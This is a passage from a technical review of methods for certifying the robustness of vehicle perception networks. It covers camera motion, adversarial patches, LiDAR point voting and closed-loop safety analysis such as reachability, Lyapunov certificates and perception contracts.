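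The sign network is probably fragile. Even without camera movement, α,β-CROWN found real counterexamples in most of the competition tasks for this family of binarised networks. A black border appears when the camera turns, but Durand and colleagues got the same result after filling it with a mirror image of the scene, so the border doesn't explain the result. However, the weakness of a benchmark network is little evidence about the sign detectors in cars.

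The "1 m" rows also need care because the simplified formulas for a change of position assume a camera looking out over a horizontal surface. Under that assumption, sideways movement slants the image. This is correct for an arrow painted on the road, but the image of a sign facing the camera would mostly shift.

For the digits, the certified share falls steadily with the size of the turn:

| Largest yaw angle | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
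|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

The share of certified digits can't rise when the range widens from 1° to 5°, because the wider range includes the narrower one. But straight lines also fit a pixel's path less well over a wider range, so some digits may lose their certificate even though the network handles them correctly. In a different experiment, *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) certified a digit classifier for image rotations between −30° and 30°. Cutting the range into pieces of 6° certified 86% of the images. Pieces of 1° certified 98%, which is every image that the network labelled correctly to begin with. The network was already robust on the 12 additional images, but the 6° pieces were too wide to prove it.

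Durand and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell a pilot whether the runway is in view. They certified only 16% of its test images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°, even though the training had included random rotations of up to 10°. The figure for shifts is surprisingly low, because the images are just 32 × 32 pixels and, with a 60° field of view, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a runway 500 m away by less than a hundredth of a pixel. Either the calculation assumed a much closer surface, or limits of the method explain most of the failures to certify.

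Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, computing the pixel bounds took about 5 minutes for a traffic sign and 31 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image, and VENUS then took an average of 89 minutes on the sign network. A 640 × 640 image has at least 400 times as many pixels as either of these images, so at the same speed per pixel, its bounds alone would take between one and nine days.

### Faster bounds with Super-DeepG

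Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA developed Super-DeepG to speed up an older method called DeepG, which also fits lines to sampled pixel values and then corrects them with a Lipschitz constant. DeepG solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel to find the best line, and it searches for the correction by repeated splitting. Both steps are poorly suited to graphics processors.

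Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues prove that the best lower line always touches at least one of the sampled points. The program can therefore try each point in turn, calculate the best slope through it directly, and keep the best result. For the correction, it divides the range into equal pieces and checks the middle of each one:

correction = smallest gap at any midpoint − L × (width of the range)/(2N)

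N is the number of pieces. The calculations are independent, so a graphics processor can do them for all pieces and pixels at the same time.

For digits rotated by up to 30° either way, Super-DeepG cut the time per image from DeepG's 211 seconds to 0.4, a factor of 526. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, the time fell from 2,390 seconds to 7.6, and both tools certified 65% of the images. Part of the gain comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card, so the times are a fair comparison of what a user would experience but not of the algorithms alone.

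The speed makes somewhat larger networks feasible. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, 36% for scaling by up to 2%, and 48% for shearing (slanting the image) by up to 2%. The classifier had no special training for such changes and labelled 59% of the images correctly. Super-DeepG took under four seconds per image to certify rotations. An earlier fast method certified at most 10% of images for rotation and ran out of memory at higher precision settings.

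Rolling a camera around its viewing direction simply rotates the image, so these certificates apply directly to a mount that has tilted to one side. Scaling the image by 2% roughly matches the effect of a flat sign getting closer, from 25 m to 24.5 m away. Super-DeepG doesn't yet handle the perspective effects of pitch and yaw, which were among the hardest changes in Durand and colleagues' tests. It also works only for classifiers, although its developers want to extend it to runway detection.

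The tests above mostly vary one kind of movement at a time. A loose mount can turn and slide in all six directions at once, and a grid with ten values for each direction has a million points. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), which deals with robot control, varies all six together, but only by up to 1° and 1 mm, and it samples random camera positions instead of covering the whole range. Any such limit also has to match the real mount, since a certificate for 1° does not cover a camera that has slipped by 3°. The section on whole vehicles covers certified estimates of position and angle.

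### Scenes that are not flat

Randomized smoothing can use the single parameter too, by adding the noise to the angle instead of the pixels. In *Certification of Semantic Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Fischer and colleagues run a classifier on copies of an image rotated by random angles. If successive rotations added up exactly, the formula for the smoothing radius would apply to the angle. With a standard deviation of 10° and a probability of 0.99 for the winning label, the radius would be 23°, however many pixels the image has. In practice, each rotation blurs the image slightly, so two small rotations don't give quite the same picture as one large one, and the proof has to allow for the difference. On ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues certified rotations of up to 30° either way for 28% of images.

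Hanjiang Hu and colleagues extended the idea from rotated images to moving cameras in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022) by adding random noise to the camera's position. They report a certified accuracy of 81.7% when the camera moves up to 10 cm forwards or backwards. They tested the method in an indoor room for which they had a dense cloud of 3D points, so they could compute the view from any position. Producing so many views takes a lot of computation. A later method by Hu and colleagues, in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023), reaches a certified accuracy of about 80% with only 30% of the computed views.

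These certificates hold with high confidence, so a few of them may be wrong. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) treats that as unacceptable for safety-critical uses. It proposes a method that avoids sampling by using the point cloud to compute linear bounds on each pixel value, then passing them to a verifier. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) provides similar bounds for Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs. It computes a darkest and a brightest possible image for a continuous range of camera positions.

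These four methods for moving cameras don't require a flat object, but they all need a 3D model of the scene. The certificate covers only images rendered from that model. If the model has a hole behind a parked van because no sensor recorded that area, the certificate doesn't cover what the camera would see there. With smoothing, the car would also need an up-to-date 3D model of the street while driving to produce the noisy views.

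### A car ahead that turns or changes distance

When the car in front turns, a new side of it comes into view, and no formula can derive the new image from the old one. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a driving simulator, CARLA, to produce a camera image and a LiDAR scan of the car ahead at any chosen angle or distance. It certifies detectors that combine both sensors and compares them with a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector.

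The method divides the parameter's range into a grid of small intervals, such as 600 intervals of 0.1° for a car that may turn by up to 30° either way. For each interval, the program makes 1,000 noisy copies of the simulated input and runs the detector on every copy, for a total of 600,000 runs per scene. The noise has separate standard deviations for the image (σx) and the LiDAR points (σp) because a change that is small for a pixel value may be large for a position. The smoothed detector outputs the median of the results.

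The grid covers only some of the angles, and smoothing fills the gaps. Let Mx be the largest ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest grid angle, and let Mp be the same for the LiDAR scan. The rule for median smoothing then gives

lower percentile = Φ( −√( (Mx/σx)² + (Mp/σp)² ) )

If Mx/σx is 0.4 and Mp/σp is 0.3, the square root is 0.5 and the lower percentile is the 31st. If the 31st percentile of the detector's confidence is at least 0.8 at every grid angle, the median confidence is also at least 0.8 at every angle in between. This bound is subject to sampling error, for which Huang and colleagues set an overall confidence level of 95%. Smoothing this way avoids most of the trouble with large perturbations, because the noise has to cover only a 0.1° step rather than the whole turn.

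The same argument gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the seven numbers that describe a 3D box (position, size and heading). The program uses these limits to calculate the smallest possible overlap with the true box and the largest possible combined volume of the two boxes. Dividing the overlap by the combined volume gives a lower bound on the IoU.

Huang and colleagues created 62 scenes for rotation and another 62 for distance, with different car colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians. As a check, they also tested the smoothed detectors every 0.01° and recorded the worst result in each scene. These are the shares of rotation scenes that met each requirement:

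| Detector | Confidence ≥ 0.8, certified for ±10° | IoU ≥ 0.5, certified for ±10° | IoU ≥ 0.5, certified for ±30° | IoU ≥ 0.5, worst tested angle within ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs (both sensors) | 89% | 100% | 53% | 98% |
| MVX-Net (both sensors) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| FocalsConv (both sensors) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND (LiDAR only) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| MonoCon (camera only) | 76% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

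MVX-Net and FocalsConv both have a certified IoU of 0% at ±30°, but for different reasons. MVX-Net's box was good enough at every tested angle in every scene, so its 0% comes from the loose bound, which assumes that all seven numbers reach their limits together, even if each can reach its limit only separately. FocalsConv produced a bad box for at least one angle in every scene.

Huang and colleagues' headline result is that, for turns of up to 30°, they can certify a confident detection in all scenes and an IoU of at least 0.5 in 53%, but in their table the first figure is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs. A car needs both certificates from the same detector. CLOCs has a certificate for confident detection in half of the scenes, so it has both in somewhere between 3% and 50% of them. One published entry must also be a mistake, because it gives MVX-Net a certified detection rate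 of 99.71% at ±30°, higher than the 93.55% measured in tests.

Smoothing can also make a detector worse. For turns of up to 20°, CLOCs kept its confidence above 0.8 in all scenes without smoothing, but in only half of them with it. At 30°, smoothing helped, raising the share of such scenes from 3% to 50%.

For a car that may be anywhere from 10 to 15 m ahead, CLOCs is certified for confidence in 61% of the scenes and for IoU in 48%. MVX-Net is certified for confidence in 85% of the scenes, but again for IoU in 0%.

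### The assumption between the grid points

All of these certificates depend on Mx and Mp, which are maximums over infinitely many angles. Huang and colleagues can't calculate them exactly because the simulator has no formula to analyse. Instead, they assume that no two images within a small enough interval differ by more than the images at its two ends, so the program only has to compare neighbouring grid images.

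The assumption is plausible for a smooth change, but it can fail. If sunlight flashes off a windscreen only between 10.03° and 10.06°, the images at 10.0° and 10.1° could be almost identical while one between them is very different. LiDAR has a similar problem at the edge of a car, where a tiny turn can move a laser beam from the bumper to a wall 30 m behind it. An earlier version of *COMMIT* (2024) acknowledges that the assumption is hard to prove and supports it with distances between randomly chosen images. Its plots show only camera images, not LiDAR scans. The certificates therefore depend on this assumption, while those of Durand and colleagues do not, because they derive L from the geometry of the camera.

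The simulated scenes are also easy. All five detectors reached 100% average precision on the simulated data, but on a standard set of real street recordings, MonoCon reaches only 19% and the other four reach between 78% and 86%. The training images and the certified scenes come from the same simulated town.

Finally, the images are only 64 × 87 pixels. With a 90° field of view, a car 15 m ahead would be about five pixels wide, which may be why every detector became much worse at that distance and why Huang and colleagues considered no greater distances. A car travelling at 30 mph needs more than 25 m to stop on a dry road, so it would have to detect a stationary vehicle from well beyond the certified range.

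## Certifying against adversarial patches and altered LiDAR points

Certificates for camera movement assume nobody has tampered with the scene. A sticker on a stop sign is instead modelled as a bounded patch, a region of limited size, anywhere in the image, whose pixels the attacker can set freely. Even at a single position, the number of possible 32 × 32 colour patches has about 7,400 digits, too many to test individually.

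The best defences mask the patch so that they don't have to search through the patterns it could carry. If the mask hides the whole patch, the proof only has to account for the patch's position.

### Double masking on a small grid

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turns this idea into a proof for image classifiers. A patch of 2 × 2 cells has 25 possible positions in an image of 6 × 6 cells. Nine masks of 3 × 3 cells, each starting at row 1, 3 or 4 and column 1, 3 or 4, are enough for at least one mask to hide the patch in any position. For example, the middle mask covers a patch on rows 3 and 4 and columns 3 and 4. In general, masks that start s cells apart must be p + s − 1 cells wide to hide every patch of width p.

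Suppose this patch makes a network read a stop sign as "speed limit". The defence works as follows:

1. Run the network once with each of the nine masks. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Leave it in place and add each of the nine masks in turn. If the answer never changes, output it.
3. If no mask passes this test, output the most common answer from step 1.

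With the middle mask, the network outputs "stop sign". The other eight masks leave part of the patch visible, and a skilled attacker might make the network output "speed limit" for seven of them and "yield" for the other. When the program tests the "yield" mask, one of the masks it adds is the middle one, which hides the patch. The network then outputs "stop sign", so the "yield" mask fails. The middle mask passes because the patch stays hidden whichever mask the program adds.

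This works if the network recognises the unaltered sign under every pair of masks, which engineers can check in advance on a labelled image. Nine masks form 36 pairs, and the nine single masks make 45 cases. If the network is right in all 45, no patch of the assumed size can change the output:

- The answers in step 1 can't all be wrong, because one mask hides the patch.
- A wrong answer can't pass step 2, because one of the added masks hides the patch and brings back the right answer.
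- Step 3 can't output a wrong answer, because the right answer would then have been in the minority and would already have passed step 2.

### Certified accuracy and running time

PatchCleanser uses 36 masks to defend 224 × 224 pixel images against a 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2% of the image. If a 75 cm stop sign filled the image, that patch would be a sticker about 11 cm wide. By the formula above, each mask is 64 pixels wide, so a pair can hide 16% of the image. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with this defence labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% without it. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% for the 2% patch and 20.5% for a patch half as wide as the image.

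The defence took 0.67 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 m. The fastest setting took 0.08 seconds per image, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. An attack can also slow the defence down, because every disagreement in step 1 leads to more runs in step 2.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later method, appears to do much better. It reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% for 2% patches with only one round of masks. It arranges the masks so that exactly six of them hide any given patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the program outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the most common label.

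However, the theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks cover the patch, not that this vote gives the right answer. Suppose an attacker designs a patch so that the classifier still gives the right label under a seventh mask but answers "speed limit" under all the others. No label then appears exactly six times, and "speed limit" wins as the most common label. A certificate would have to rule this out, so the 75.5% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

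It is closer to a weaker guarantee, under which the program raises an alarm whenever masked answers disagree. Xiang and colleagues measured 74.3% for that guarantee with patches covering 2% of the image. An alarm could help a car that can slow down safely, but an attacker can trigger it at will. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified alarms to some images on which the masked answers disagree even without an attack.

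### When the image may already contain a patch

A PatchCleanser certificate applies to an unaltered image, but a car may receive an image that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking defences can't certify such an image if the patch has changed the network's prediction. Those defences certify an image only if the predictions for its masked versions match the prediction for the unmasked image, but the mask that hides the patch restores the prediction the network would make without it.

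MRCert uses more masks. If one mask produces a label that no three further masks can change, MRCert can certify that label. The certified label is the one the unaltered image would have received, provided the image contains at most one patch of the assumed size. It can still be wrong if the network misclassifies the unaltered image.

The table gives results on ImageNet for 32 × 32 patches. *PatchCURE* (2023) builds on double masking, while VOT takes a vote over a network's predictions on partial views of the image. The last column gives the share of test images for which the method is guaranteed to return both the right label and a certificate after any attack with one such patch.

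| Method | Correct on clean images | Certified on clean images | Certified after any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | Impossible |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The comparison with PatchCleanser is rough because the networks differ, but the newer methods have not raised the share of certified clean images. The progress is in the last column, where even MRCert covers fewer than one image in six. With 16 × 16 patches, which occupy 0.5% of the image, MRCert reaches 38.7%. Certifying the 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

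### Hidden objects and false objects

Street images contain many objects. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels, but a car also needs each object's location.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) protects detectors against patches that hide objects. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, blanking out a different side each time, for a total of 120 runs. Any line that doesn't cross the patch leaves one side free of it, so the defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape. ObjectSeeker then combines the bounding boxes from these runs with those from the full image and merges duplicates.

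This last step could let an attacker's box replace a good one. The program therefore drops a box only if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. Suppose a run without the patch finds only the upper half of a pedestrian's true box. If the program drops that half-box, the full-image box that replaces it covers more than 60% of the half, and so more than 30% of the true box. Merging only enlarges boxes, so some box in the output always covers at least that much.

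To prove that a patch can't hide an object, ObjectSeeker needs only one run for each possible patch position that masks the patch and still detects the object. Proving that a patch can't create a false object would require every run to be free of false boxes, including those where the patch is fully visible. ObjectSeeker doesn't attempt this, and pooling boxes from 121 runs makes a false box more likely to reach the final output. This gap matters because, in field tests on real cars, attacks using fake signs succeeded far more often than attempts to hide real ones.

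On KITTI, a collection of street recordings, the defence barely changed the average precision of a detector called YOLOR, from 93.2% to 92.9%. These are the shares of objects it certified against one patch covering 1% of the image:

| Position of the patch | Certified objects |
|---|---|
| Well away from the object | 82.3% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% |
| On the object | 10.3% |

A KITTI image has about 1,242 × 375 pixels, so a square patch covering 1% of the image is about 68 pixels wide. A patch that size can completely cover a distant pedestrian, and no detector could be certified to find the pedestrian in that case.

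The percentages also use a loose standard, counting an object as detected if a box with the right label overlaps it at all, even if the box fills the whole image. For an IoU of at least 0.5, Xiang and colleagues give certificates only against patches well away from the object. On a set of everyday photographs, these certificates covered 48.3% of objects, compared with 58.9% under the looser standard.

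ObjectSeeker took 40 milliseconds per image when it used 10 lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics cards. At that rate, a car with six cameras, each recording 25 frames per second, would need 48 such cards.

Few later detector defences come with proofs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng et al., 2025) found that attacks tailored to existing defences can substantially bypass them. *Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka et al.) still calls ObjectSeeker the state of the art.

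### Voting on LiDAR points

Some image defences use votes instead of masks. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 17 certified patch defences, explains that a network can classify many small regions separately. A patch reaches only a limited number of regions, so it cannot overturn a large enough lead in the vote. The same argument works for LiDAR if the attacker can alter only a limited number of points.

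PointGuard classifies many small random samples of an object's points and takes the most common label. Suppose the object has 1,000 points, each sample contains 16, and an attacker alters r points. The probability that a sample avoids all the altered points is about (1 − r/1000)¹⁶. For r = 31, this is just over 60%, so the attack affects fewer than 40% of the samples. If the network labelled 90% of the samples correctly before the attack, more than half are still correct afterwards. But the 90% is estimated from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

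*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes this chance of error. It sorts the points into fixed groups, using a formula that depends only on each point's own coordinates, and gives each group one vote. Suppose 80 of 100 groups vote "car", 15 "pedestrian" and 5 something else. An added or deleted point changes only one group, and even if 32 groups switch from "car" to "pedestrian", "car" still wins by 48 to 47. The label therefore withstands any 32 added or deleted points. A moved point can change two groups, the one it leaves and the one it enters, so the limit for moved points is 16.

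Real road users often return too few points for this to work well. If a LiDAR's beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, a person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall returns roughly 80 points at a distance of 20 m. Dividing these points into 100 groups would leave many empty. With ten groups of eight, even a unanimous vote withstands only four added or deleted points.

That may be enough for a few stray returns from drizzle, but not for laser spoofing, which can create false points or suppress real ones. Early laboratory attacks added around a hundred false points, and later ones thousands. An attacker with that much control could create or replace all the points of a pedestrian at 20 m, and no method that relies only on those points could certify the right label. Defending against this requires another sensor or a check on whether the laser returns are genuine.

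PointCert's tests also used collections of single objects, not street scans. In a car, another program first has to find the points that belong to a pedestrian, and the certificate doesn't cover that step. COMMIT does certify detectors that use LiDAR, but against changes in another car's angle or distance rather than altered points.

### Several patches, larger patches and video

Most of these certificates assume a single patch. To handle two, PatchCleanser has to hide both in each round, so its certificate requires the right answer under every combination of four masks. In a test on 500 images, it certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT can certify any 224 × 224 image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels.

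Detectors have the same problem. *DisPatch* (2025) found that ObjectSeeker became much less effective when most images contained several patches. In a simulation, Onoda and colleagues covered the whole scene with an adversarial texture, and the share of people detected fell by 35 percentage points even with ObjectSeeker. Both attacks are outside the perturbation set covered by ObjectSeeker's proof, so neither result contradicts it.

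An unknown patch shape is easier to handle than an unknown size, but it lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues show that masks for six rectangles, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels, can hide any rectangular patch covering up to 1% of the image. Certified accuracy is then 49.8%, down from 68.2% for a square patch. The guarantee no longer applies if the real patch is larger than the assumed one. ObjectSeeker can run without an assumed size, but certifying its robustness still requires one.

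A sticker also takes up more of the full camera image as the car approaches, so it can outgrow the assumed size. Cropping the image around the sign keeps the sticker's share constant, but the classifier then relies on a detector to find the sign.

All these methods treat each video frame separately. One certified frame may be enough for a stop sign, but proving that the detector never loses a pedestrian requires a certificate for every frame. To save time, Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some of the frames, which would leave the others without a guarantee. A sticker has to stay in the same place on an object from one frame to the next, which restricts the attacker, but none of these certificates uses that restriction.

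## From a certified component to a safe vehicle

A car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) takes almost four seconds to stop. A camera running at ten frames per second records 38 images in that time, but a patch certificate covers only one of them. To show that the car stops in time, engineers have to account for how the network's outputs affect the car's movement and how that movement affects what the sensors record next.

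Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write this loop as one equation for a car that keeps to its lane:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( s( x(t), e ) ) ) )

The state x contains the car's position and heading, and e stands for conditions such as lighting and road surface. The sensors s turn both into an image. The network h estimates the car's offset from the lane centre, the controller g computes a steering angle, and f gives the car's state a moment later. Engineers call this closed-loop operation because the car's actions change its later inputs. A robustness certificate applies only to h.

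### Why certified frames do not add up

A low sun or a fixed noise pattern can hide the same object in many successive frames. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of frames, and a tracker can cope if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of any five frames in a row. The chance of missing all five is about three in a billion if the misses are independent, but could be as high as 2% if they share a cause. An engineer can't tell which case applies from per-frame failure rates.

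The loop can also produce inputs for which engineers have not certified the network. If the network places the lane centre 20 cm too far to the left, the controller steers left, and the next image, taken from the new position, may lie outside every perturbation set built around the recorded images.

On the other hand, some failures of the network don't matter. Hsieh and colleagues point out that a car moves smoothly, so an analysis of the whole system can disregard an occasional wrong output. A vehicle can therefore be safe even if many frames have no certificate.

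Safe driving also depends on distances and speeds, while most certificates concern labels or overlaps. Some overlap guarantees can be converted into limits on distance error. If a 3D box overlaps a 4.5 m long car with an IoU of at least 0.5, the box's nearest point can't be more than 2.25 m beyond the car's rear bumper, because otherwise the box would cover less than half of the car. COMMIT certifies overlaps like this in simulation, but only for distances up to 15 m.

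### From a distance error to a braking point

Suppose someone has proved that the measured distance to a stationary obstacle is always within 2 m of the true distance. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

to stop. A measured distance of 45.3 m can mean a true distance of 43.3 m, so the car has to start braking when the measurement falls to 45.3 m. It also travels 2 m between frames. Unless the reaction time already includes the wait for the next frame, the limit has to be 47.3 m.

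The assumption about the road matters more than the 2 m. If the surface is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 m to stop, and even a perfect distance measurement wouldn't prevent the crash.

With the wait for a frame included, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 10 m/s (23 mph) for a car whose certificate ends at 15 m.

If the detector misses the obstacle, the 2 m limit doesn't apply because there is no measurement. Suppose it misses the obstacle for five frames after the car should have started to brake. The car then brakes 10 m too late and hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. So the argument also needs a guarantee that the detector finds every relevant obstacle in time, and no method described so far provides one for a full-size detector on real roads.

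### Reachability analysis

The braking example has a formula for the entire manoeuvre. When a manoeuvre has no such formula, reachability analysis computes the set of states the car could be in after each step and checks that none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

Take a controller that corrects a fifth of the measured offset from the lane centre at every step. If y is the true offset and the measurement error e is at most 0.1 m either way, then

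next y = y − 0.2(y + e) = 0.8y − 0.2e

A car that starts within 0.5 m of the lane's centre is within 0.42 m after one step and within about 0.14 m after ten. A 3.5 m lane leaves 0.85 m on either side of a centred car 1.8 m wide, so the car provably stays in its lane.

The result depends on tracking shared variables, as it does with the layers of a network. If the program treats y and the measurement as independent ranges, it must allow for a car at the far left whose measured position is at the far right. The computed offset then grows from 0.5 m to 0.62 m, 0.76 m and 0.94 m, and by the third step the program can no longer rule out a lane departure.

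For a learned controller, the program also has to bound the network's output at every step. Adding a camera is much harder because nobody has an exact formula for how a street scene becomes an image. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of aircraft landing in which researchers represented the camera's geometry as a network and joined it to the network that controls the aircraft. According to the paper, this approach gives strong guarantees but takes expertise and has to be tailored to each application.

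Computing time is a problem if the car has to check each plan while driving. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) replaces the most computationally intensive part of the calculation with a network that outputs the reachable set directly. But the network can underestimate that set, so the check doesn't prove that a plan is safe unless someone also bounds the network's error.

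### Lyapunov certificates

A Lyapunov certificate avoids tracking the system step by step by using a function V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and that falls as the system moves. If V falls throughout a region the system can't leave, the system must approach the target from any starting point in that region, however long it takes. In the lane example, V = |y| falls at every step as long as the car is more than 0.1 m from the centre. The measurement error prevents a proof that the car gets any closer.

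For a neural controller, researchers often train V as a second network and then use a verifier to search for any state where V doesn't decrease. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) runs this search with branch and bound and linear bounds, the same techniques that verifiers use on single networks. One test system is a pendulum whose motor can produce only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The paper also certifies a version in which a network estimates the state because the controller can't measure all of it, and describes the result as the first formal neural certificate for the pendulum under these conditions.

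*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball at a chosen height. The system has three state variables, and the dReal solver confirmed that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the chosen region. The controller appears to work in a larger region than the certificate covers.

These systems are far simpler than a vehicle in traffic, and their measurements are a few physical quantities rather than images. The proofs also hold only if the equations of motion are correct, and for a car those equations would have to include tyre grip. Stability is also only part of safety, since a car that stays in its lane can still hit a stopped lorry.

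### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, which includes Hsieh, Li and their colleagues, separates the camera problem from the control problem. A perception contract M gives, for each true state, a set of estimates that the perception system may output. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the network's estimate always lies in the set M.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimates from M the controller receives.

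The braking example has this form, with M(d) containing every distance from d − 2 to d + 2. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the idea to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. The driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit.

Correctness can be proved because it involves only the controller and the equations of motion. Researchers estimate conformance from samples instead, because nobody can write down how lighting and weather affect the image. Hsieh and colleagues first did this for a lane-keeping system with three state variables and a lane detector called LaneNet. LaneNet's outputs matched the contract more than 90% of the time in some conditions, but matched it poorly in parts of the state space.

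Li and colleagues extended the method to aircraft and drones. Their program learns a contract from samples across a range of conditions, then computes the reachable set. If that set extends beyond the safe region, the program divides the starting states into smaller groups, removes conditions in which perception works badly, and tries again. It ends with either a set of conditions in which the contract is strong enough to prove safety, or a counterexample. They used the real perception software but simulated the flights:

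| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing through gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Estimates inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe flights in approved conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe flights in rejected conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The approved conditions amount to an operational design domain for lighting, and they weren't obvious in advance. In nearly normal ambient light, the aircraft's system failed at certain sun angles because glare hid the runway markings, but in dimmer light the same angles helped.

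However, the safety theorem requires every estimate to lie inside the contract. In the 30 landings, 98.6% of estimates did, leaving about 14 per landing outside. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the real perception system. The evidence that these errors are harmless is that all 30 landings succeeded, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues also warn that their conformance figures hold only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

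*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract in reverse to correct errors while the car is driving. Given a measurement, a Bayesian neural network (one that produces a spread of answers) lists true states that could have led to it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were true. If the detector measures 46 m but the true distance could be anything from 42 m to 48 m, the car brakes as if it were 42 m.

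They tested this on simulated adaptive cruise control in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six weather settings and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54, but with a small YOLO detector and LaneNet, it crashed or left its lane in 45, including every scenario with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the average driving time by only 2.8%.

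In the other 12, the logs showed that the true state had been outside the predicted range. This should be expected, since the range contained the true state for only 91.2% of separate test data. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, while another controller had none. All three controllers used the same perception networks, so how large a perception error the vehicle can tolerate depends on the rest of the vehicle.

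The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is plausible for braking, but not always for steering. A sharp right turn can save a car at the left edge of its lane, but would push a car at the right edge out of the lane.

### Certified position from a known sign

Perception contracts estimate the size of the error from data, but for an object with a known shape, geometry can give a hard limit on the error. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes a set guaranteed to contain the camera's pose, meaning its position and three angles relative to a sign or runway marking.

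Before the drive, their program divides all the poses under consideration into small boxes. For each box, it computes every pixel the sign could cover from any pose in that box. When a real image arrives, the program discards each box whose computed area doesn't contain the sign. It then uses the sign's corners to narrow down the remaining boxes. Every step rounds outwards, so the program can't discard the true pose.

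The method was tested on 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign from an event camera, a sensor that responds to changes in brightness and picks up edges well. The true pose was inside the computed set every time. After basic noise removal, the set filled 1.17% of the space of possible poses on average. Because that space has six dimensions, the reduction in each one is much smaller. If all six ranges shrank equally, each would still be 48% as wide as before, so a distance range of 1 m would shrink only to about half a metre.

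The guarantee assumes that the sign is clearly visible, that noise doesn't erase its edges, and that no more than 1% of the pixels are wrong. Ladner and colleagues chose the 1% figure by looking at their own recordings. The camera was no more than about 1.5 m from the sign, and there was no controller in the loop. Cleaning each image took 2.1 seconds on average. A car at 20 m/s travels 43 m in that time, almost its entire stopping distance. Ladner and colleagues expect a version on a graphics processor to be much faster.

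Their method handles only one object in the image. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) adds a certified detector that finds the target in a cluttered scene before a second network estimates the pose. The resulting pose estimates for a traffic sign stayed within the certified error, but according to Ladner and colleagues the approach doesn't cover all six dimensions of the pose. Neither method could locate a pedestrian, because pedestrians have no fixed shape.

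### Certificates for policies over many steps

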